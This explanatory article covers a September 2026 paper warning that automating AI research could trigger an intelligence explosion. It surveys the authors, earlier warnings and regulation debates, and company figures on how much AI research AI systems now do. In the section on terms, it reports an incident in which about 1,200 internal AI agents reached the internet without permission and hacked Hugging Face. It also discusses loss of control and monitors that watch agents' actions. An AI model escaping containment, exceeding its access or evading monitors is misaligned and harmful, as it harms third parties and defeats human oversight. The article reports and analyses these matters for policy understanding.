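# The September 2026 intelligence-explosion warning and its authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

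## The September 2026 paper and its industry authors

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI systems are on course to take over most AI research within a few years, and that progress could then speed up so much that advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. They ask governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and limit the acceleration, and prepare society for its effects.

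Two of the authors, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did much of the early work behind today's AI and have warned about its dangers for years, so their names were to be expected. The authors also include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research, so Pachocki and Clark were warning about their own colleagues' work. How much the three industry authors add to the warning depends partly on what each can see from his position and on whether he was speaking only for himself.

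### The terms

*Automation of AI research* means AI systems doing the work of building AI, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. It comes in degrees. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists some early and partial cases in which people have used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, help write the code of new AI systems, and run experiments that improve those systems step by step. Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them, although people still had to step in where the systems failed.

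*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Ord describes it as a chain in which each AI creates the next, and Chan and colleagues call it a "recursive feedback loop". In *AI面临失控？*, an article about Pachocki on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 uses the term strictly to mean AI that improves itself with no human involved. In the looser sense, people can share the work as long as the AI systems help produce their own successors.

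The loop might lead to an *intelligence explosion*, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who used it in the mid-1960s for machines that design better machines. The loop can run for a long time without an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the extra research labour may then only keep progress at its old speed. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely enough to measure, and they leave that for later work.

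The paper focuses mostly on the *software-driven intelligence explosion*, which comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. It does so because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own AI systems in-house, often before any public release. Insiders can observe this use directly. Companies use their research systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen before anyone outside noticed, as Chan and colleagues point out. Some companies publish figures on it, but unevenly and by their own choice.

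*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain AI systems. A single escape from a test environment does not meet that definition. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its internal AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues cite this incident to illustrate how AI systems can get around containment. They fear a more serious case, in which networks of AI systems keep running outside their operators' computers and people struggle to contain them.

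### What kind of document it is

The paper came out through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, on the technology site The Next Web. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation where Chan works, has a plain-language summary with the same date and title, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* links to the Cambridge programme's copy. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, called the full document a white paper, which seems about right. It has 92 references and a mathematical supplement, like an academic article, but much of the text is advice to governments.

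The advice is milder than the headlines. The authors write that policymakers "should urgently" act on three broad priorities, but they introduce most of the specific measures with "should consider". These include requiring standard reports from the companies and limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which GovAI's summary more bluntly calls "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz have therefore endorsed the view that governments should seriously and promptly consider a list of possible laws, but they have not endorsed any particular one.

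The authors also hedge their central claim, writing that models able to automate their own improvement "could" create an intelligence explosion. Olson wrote that such models "will create" one, but added further down that the authors consider it far from certain.

Co-authoring the September paper is a stronger commitment than signing an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of frontier AI companies, those that develop the most capable general AI models, signed in July 2026. The letter is a few paragraphs long, makes a single request to the US government and has 1,171 signatures, including Pachocki's. Someone who signs a letter agrees to a short text, usually drafted by other people, and may only be expressing broad sympathy. A co-author answers for the whole argument, including the passages on where the evidence is weak, although the paper has 22 co-authors and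 not all of them necessarily checked every equation.

Stan reported that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is not a company position. GovAI does not address this in its summary, which leaves Stan's reporting as the basis for the claim, but the paper's format is consistent with it. The authors list their institutions beneath their names to identify themselves, as academics do, which does not imply that the institutions approve of the contents.

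Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not issue a joint appeal, though news coverage could easily have given that impression. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg report in which executives of the four companies jointly urged policymakers to watch how far AI systems had come in improving themselves. That is a fair enough description of some of the people involved, but it wrongly suggests that the companies themselves made the appeal.

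### The three industry authors

Among the paper's industry authors, Pachocki has the job closest to its subject. He has been OpenAI's chief scientist since May 2024, when he took over from the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and he sets the direction of the company's research. OpenAI has publicly said that it aims to build a "truly automated AI researcher" in less than two years, as 杨 notes. Someone in his position would see unreleased models, the results of training runs and the company's own measurements of how much work its AI systems do well before any of it became public. In early September Pachocki published an essay on where this work was heading, which Chan and colleagues cite as evidence that frontier AI companies intend to automate AI research.

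The same is true of Clark, although he does not direct the training of models. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic made him its Head of Public Benefit and put him in charge of the Anthropic Institute, an in-house body that studies the effects of AI and reports on them to the public. The institute took in three existing research teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of their abilities; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which follows AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic says the institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess".

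Several of the paper's themes had come up in Clark's work months before it appeared. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, published on 7 May, Anthropic (2026) listed the institute's research questions. One was how to measure the overall speed of AI research and development to give early warning of recursive self-improvement. Another was how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. The institute also planned to ask at what points people could slow such an explosion down, and whether governments or companies should hold that power. In June, Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, published an article on Anthropic's progress towards recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues take one of their main figures from it, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI systems write. The public can therefore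 learn much of what Clark knew from these publications, although Anthropic chose what to release and Clark had a hand in that choice.

Much less is public about what Horvitz could see. He became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer in 2020, and he mainly advises people across the company on scientific questions rather than running a laboratory that builds frontier models. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and also develops its own AI models, so Horvitz probably hears more than an academic would. But Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on how those companies use AI in their own research, and quote nothing comparable from Microsoft. Horvitz adds the judgement of a senior computer scientist inside a big technology company, but no new facts about what happens there that a reader can identify.

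### The rest of the author list

The industry authors are a small minority. The table sorts all 22 authors by the affiliations that they gave on the paper.

| Affiliation given | Authors |
|---|---|
| AI and technology companies | Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI); Eric Horvitz (Microsoft); Jack Clark (Anthropic); Anton Korinek (University of Virginia, Anthropic) |
| Universities, some with a second institute | Christoph Winter (Cambridge, Institute for Law & AI); Andrew Barto (Massachusetts Amherst); Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto, Vector Institute); Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Montréal, LawZero); Dawn Song (California, Berkeley); Hilary Greaves, Ben Bariach and Philip Torr (Oxford); Thore Graepel (University College London); Sheila McIlraith (Toronto, Vector Institute); Jeff Clune (British Columbia, Vector Institute); Sören Mindermann (Cambridge) |
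| Other organisations | Alan Chan (GovAI); Tom Davidson (Forethought); Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute); Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation); Sam Manning (Foundation for American Innovation and GovAI); Girish Sastry (Guidelight) |

Asterisks mark two names, Chan at the start of the list and Mindermann at the end. On research papers, an asterisk usually marks people who shared the main work or who handle correspondence, and the first and last places tend to go to the lead writer and the senior researcher. Chan and Mindermann therefore very likely led the writing, and neither lists a company. Winter, listed second, is a lawyer. He is an assistant professor at Cambridge, the founding director of the Institute for Law & AI and an adviser to the European Union's AI Office, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Christoph Winter*.

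Several of the outside authors had worked on the question before. Eth and Davidson published an analysis in 2025 of whether automation would cause a software-driven intelligence explosion, and Chan and Greaves co-wrote a March 2026 paper on how to measure the automation of AI research. Seven of the 22, including Hinton, Bengio, Song and Mindermann, had also co-written a May 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. None of the three industry authors co-wrote any of these works. An author list cannot show who wrote which passage, but it seems that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz endorsed an argument developed largely by people outside the companies.

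Two of the other authors also have company ties. Korinek, an economist, lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations. He joined Anthropic on leave from the university to lead work on how AI could change the nature of economic activity, and his team belongs to the institute that Clark runs. The paper's two Anthropic authors therefore both come from the part of the company that studies AI's effects and talks to the public about them.

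Song, a computer security researcher, gives only Berkeley as her affiliation on the paper. According to Stan, the Wall Street Journal reported that she is also vice president of AI research at Meta. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, in *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, had already covered her move in June, when she joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs under its head, Nat Friedman, with colleagues from her security start-up Virtue AI. Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, gave her the same title later that month. She kept her Berkeley professorship, so the affiliation on the paper is accurate but incomplete. The paper therefore lists four authors with a post at a technology company, when there were five.

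### Who is missing

No author lists an affiliation with Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, although Chan and colleagues quote Google on how widely its staff use AI in technical work. None lists an affiliation with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or with any organization in China, where developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Chan and colleagues do, however, thank a translator for a Chinese version of the paper, and they want countries to negotiate agreements on dangerous AI development.

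The list doesn't include any chief executives either. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are all absent. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they disagree, since Chan and Mindermann may not have asked them. But a chief executive, together with the board, decides how fast a company trains and releases its models. A chief scientist or the head of an in-house institute can press for a slower pace but can be overruled.

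## Earlier warnings and earlier calls for regulation, 1959 to early 2026

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the September paper, and AI companies had been asking governments to regulate them since at least 2023. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on X on 3 October 2026 that the idea went back a long way but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. In 2009 Horvitz co-chaired a panel of AI researchers who considered the idea and were mostly sceptical of it.

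### Good's argument

Good (1959) made the core of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. He thought this might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

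The better-known version grew out of talks that Good gave in 1962 and 1963. He published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which later writers often date to 1966. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
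3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence was left far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later took up the argument in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, which also quotes Good's mistaken forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

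The third step is fairly solid. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. The fourth step is weaker because Good's definition doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take to find, so his loop could run without becoming an explosion. Chan and colleagues try to fill this gap with measurements. They also start from a weaker assumption than Good, since their AI systems only have to be good at AI research.

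People still disagree about whether the process has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, some observers think researchers' use of AI looks like the early stages of Good's loop, while others find it about as remarkable as the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

### The 2008–09 panel

In 2008 Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. He convened a panel of AI researchers to examine public worries about AI's long-term future, and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz among the panel's members. The panel discussed these worries by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

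The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), came out that August. It described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" among the panelists, who were equally doubtful about a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that dealt with these questions also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

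The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, during a moratorium on their own research. But they warned against reading too much into the parallel. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly described progress in their field as "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

Some panellists did want more research on a possible "intelligence explosion". They recommended defining the term better and classifying the different forms it might take, so that researchers could estimate how likely each was. Seventeen years later, Chan and colleagues still had no definition precise enough to use for measurement. The panel was more worried about some nearer-term risks, such as malicious software that could learn and reason about its victims.

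Horvitz and Selman were summarising a group's discussion, so the report shows the mainstream view among the researchers Horvitz had brought together but doesn't establish what he himself believed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides, Selman later recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had felt that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist. About five years after the panel, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

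By 2026 Horvitz had co-authored a paper that says heads of government "urgently need to understand and prepare for" an intelligence explosion. The advice to the public had changed from reassurance to preparation, though the two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since the later one says only that an explosion could happen.

### The requests of 2023

Horvitz had changed his public position well before then. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both chairs of the 2009 panel signed it, as did at least eight of the September paper's other authors: Hinton, Bengio, Song, Barto, McIlraith, Torr, Clune and Greaves.

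The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. So did Microsoft's Horvitz and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The organisers' announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The statement's brevity helped to attract these names. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Elon Musk signed it, but TIME noted that the most powerful people at the AI companies did not. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) observed that the 22-word extinction statement hardly had more nuance, but had dropped the pause. The signatories of the May statement had therefore agreed that the danger was grave, but not on any particular response to it.

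Altman had been more specific two weeks earlier, on 16 May, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability level (The Washington Times, 2023). When senators asked which rules he would write, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, and safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. He also proposed audits by independent experts (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

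The head of a frontier AI company had publicly asked Congress for strict oversight more than three years before the September paper. The licence he proposed, which an agency could revoke, is at least as strong as most of what Chan and colleagues suggest. He was talking about powerful models in general, though, and didn't single out the automation of AI research.

Company staff were also writing policy papers with academics by then. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for regulating the most capable models. Its co-authors included Horvitz and Korinek, who was not yet at Anthropic, and their affiliations included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Clark co-wrote two papers that spring. One, with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The other, with Bengio and others, was about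 testing models for extreme risks.

### The companies and actual bills

The companies supported regulation more selectively once legislators produced bills. In 2024, the state senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to remain able to shut the models down. It would also have allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers over catastrophic harm.

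OpenAI opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

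OpenAI's position was somewhat consistent, since the licensing agency Altman wanted in 2023 would have been federal. But by 2025 the company was no longer asking for federal licensing either. In March it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership between government and industry that would also relieve companies of burdensome state laws. In May, according to the Washington Post, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, a position that is hard to reconcile with licensing.

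Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Developers also had to summarize for the state any assessments they made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This was an early legal step towards the visibility that Chan and colleagues want. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, but OpenAI did not. Newsom signed it at the end of that month.

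New York's RAISE Act, a similar measure for the largest developers, became law in December 2025 after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support and said they would prefer a federal law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that had announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly.

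The sharpest split was over federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed barring the states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Horvitz, who works for Microsoft, publicly disagreed, telling a meeting of AI researchers that such bans would hold back progress, according to the Guardian. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

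The industry authors came from companies with different records on regulation. Anthropic had supported a modest but binding state law. OpenAI had mostly resisted state legislation or tried to soften it, so Pachocki's endorsement of government oversight in 2026 went further than his company's recent lobbying. Horvitz had already disagreed publicly with Microsoft's lobbyists.

### The 2024 *Science* paper

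The closest predecessor to the September paper is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The two papers share seven authors: Bengio, Hinton, Song, Clune, McIlraith, Torr and Mindermann.

None of the 2024 *Science* paper's 25 authors listed a frontier AI company as an affiliation. Almost all gave a university, and the rest gave research organisations such as RAND. The acknowledgements, however, list some company ties. Clune was a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, had joined that company after the manuscript was written. Hadfield had been a policy adviser to OpenAI until 2023. Several others ran or had founded smaller technology companies. So academics with company ties had put their names to this kind of warning before, but no full-time leader at a frontier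 company had joined them on this paper.

Clark and Horvitz had co-written work on AI governance with academics for years before the September 2026 paper. Pachocki's inclusion is the main difference from the policy papers of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* had at least two OpenAI authors who worked on policy and governance, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, whereas Pachocki directs the research that the September paper is about.

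The 2026 list also differs from the 2024 list in having no Chinese institutions. Four of the 2024 authors worked at Chinese universities. One was Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

In substance, the two papers differ most in their treatment of automated AI research. Bengio and colleagues gave it one sentence, noting that people were increasingly using AI to automate programming, data collection and chip design. Elsewhere they wrote that AI might "progress explosively" and that systems better than people across many critical fields might arrive "within the current decade or the next". Chan and colleagues base their whole argument on the feedback loop and report that some experts expect full automation within a few years.

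The earlier paper was often blunter than the later one about what governments should do. It said regulators "can and should require" companies to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. Developers would bear the burden of proof and would have to produce *safety cases*, structured arguments backed by evidence that their plans kept the risks acceptable. The paper also said governments had to be ready to license the most capable future systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. It called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

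The 2026 paper repeats some of these proposals in milder language. For instance, it includes auditors among the measures that governments "should consider". It also adds measures to limit the speed of progress itself, including the speed limit on capabilities and agreements between countries to slow down together. Bengio and colleagues had suggested a different mechanism, in which strict rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capability milestones and would relax if progress slowed. It isn't possible to tell whether the company authors influenced the milder wording. The 22 authors may simply have found it easier to agree on a list of options.

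### What researchers said in private

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also gives some evidence of what less prominent researchers thought. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, and promised them anonymity. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

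The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. They found seven of the 25 participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers gave than of how many hold each view.

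Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would amplify all the other risks or happen faster than people could adapt. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, but doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Some participants thought computing power or data would run short. Many expected AI to master running experiments well before it could judge which ideas were worth testing.

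Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. The company researchers said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that raising such topics at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

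This gap has at least two possible explanations. Company researchers had watched progress up close and had seen earlier objections fail, which would make their views better informed. But people who already hold these views are also more likely to join AI companies, and companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and both are probably partly true. The same difficulty applies to the views of Pachocki and Clark.

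Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve the strongest coding and research systems for internal use. The body of the paper gives a lower figure. Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the others gave mixed answers. Participants most often attributed secrecy to competitive advantage, followed by the shortage of computing power. One former company researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing could do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, so a company might earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. Those who expected public release pointed out that companies have to show investors growing revenue.

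Participants were divided over *red lines*, fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Even supporters saw practical problems. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while a ban on "self-improvement" targets the right thing, but nobody knows how to measure self-improvement. Others worried about verification or thought a limit set too early would block useful work.

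Transparency was more popular, though it is hard to say by how much. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures, but in the body they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Both can be true, since people may favour reporting requirements without ranking them above red lines, but the paper gives no count for the broader claim. The most common ideas were mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research and more outside insight into internal deployment. Chan and colleagues put much the same measures first, but their speed limit would face many of the objections that participants raised against red lines.

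### Forecasts by Pachocki and Clark

Pachocki and Clark had both said publicly, months before September, that AI research would soon be automated. Pachocki predicted an autonomous AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system, made up of many AI agents, by 2028, according to Lermen (2026).

In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) estimated a 60% or greater chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning that a system could plausibly build its own successor. He called this a "reluctant view" and wrote that he was not sure society was ready. He said he had based the estimate on publicly available information, so outsiders can check his reasoning.

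Lermen cautions readers to consider the commercial context of such statements. That context matters particularly for Pachocki. OpenAI was trying to build the system he predicted, so his dates were partly a forecast and partly his own department's schedule.

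## What AI companies saw inside their own research by September 2026

The first of Pachocki's two dates was September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had its AI "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. It still aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

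Measurements like these were the main advantage Pachocki and Clark had over outsiders, who mostly lacked them. CSET says public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and it considers the existing evidence too thin to forecast where automation is heading.

### Agent workdays at OpenAI

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. OpenAI calculated this by converting its coding agents' total running time into eight-hour days. The ratio had been below one before June, so it roughly tripled over the summer.

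An agent workday measures time, not output. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for two hours each, that counts as one agent workday, even if only one of them fixes it and a person could have done so in ten minutes. The total also includes agents that other agents start, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and many of them run at the same time. The total would fall if OpenAI made its agents twice as fast at the same jobs.

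The 3.1 figure is better evidence of how quickly researchers changed their habits. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

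Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI and Anthropic counted different agents and different staff, so their ratios don't show that Anthropic had automated twice as much as OpenAI. Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

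OpenAI also published figures that come closer to measuring results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that period, so the increase can't all be credited to the agents.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out sessions where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The "research intern" can handle some jobs that would take a person days, but it still needs a fair amount of supervision. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

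OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. Two smaller changes are harder to inflate than a count of agent hours. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

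### Code written by Claude

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, the June article by Favaro and Clark, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic measured Claude's share of its production code by counting the lines it could trace to Claude. People typed less than 20% of the code, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well.

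When AI writes a large share of the code, the gain in productivity can be much smaller. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that engineers were probably less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code. AI makes code easy to produce, so people ask for a lot of code they would not have bothered to write themselves.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because counting lines doesn't measure quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

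Even if the code is good, writing it is only part of a researcher's job. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would only go twice as fast. Anthropic had already run into this problem, because its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it.

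### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September Anthropic published a measure meant to cover research as a whole. Favaro and another colleague, Phillie Wright, wrote *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Clark set the direction of the research. The main finding was that by August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

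The figure comes from a scale of automation levels, which 박 (2026) explains in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on the forum of a Korean community of AI developers. At level 3 Claude collaborates with people, at level 4 it leads, and at level 5 it works fully autonomously. An AI model assigns the levels. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, with 26% at level 4 and none at level 5.

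Claude took the lead in 26% of the work and a substantial part in almost all of it, so people did little of the other 74% by themselves. The figure does not mean that research went 26% faster. The jump from 1% in March looks dramatic partly because the scale has steps. If a lot of work was already near the top of level 3, a modest improvement in Claude or slightly more trust from staff could have moved much of it into level 4 within a few months.

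Anthropic published this figure alongside others on oversight and computing power. The table lists all three, with what outsiders would need to check them, according to 박.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Needed for an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude led | 26% in August 2026 | A common method, and a test of the AI judge by a third party or with another company's model |
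| Oversight of AI agents | In August 2026, monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | Published detection rates for known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past the monitors |
| Computing power for safety research | 6% of the computing used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and 12% of the part that AI led | Published definitions of the categories, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample |

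The safety share is far below the third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for in 2024. The comparison is rough because computing is only one part of a budget, some safety research needs little computing, and a single week in July may not have been typical. Anthropic said it expected its figures to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down.

### Tests of Claude's research ability

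The main work left to people was deciding what to try next and which results to believe. Anthropic has tested Claude on several parts of research, and Claude does much better on those where someone else has set the goal.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so a real training run would speed up far less.

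In a more open-ended project, Anthropic's researchers asked teams of Claude agents to work out how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed all of the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

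Anthropic's test of Claude's research judgement is less impressive than it first looks, because it used only moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. The company took 129 such moments from real research sessions, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

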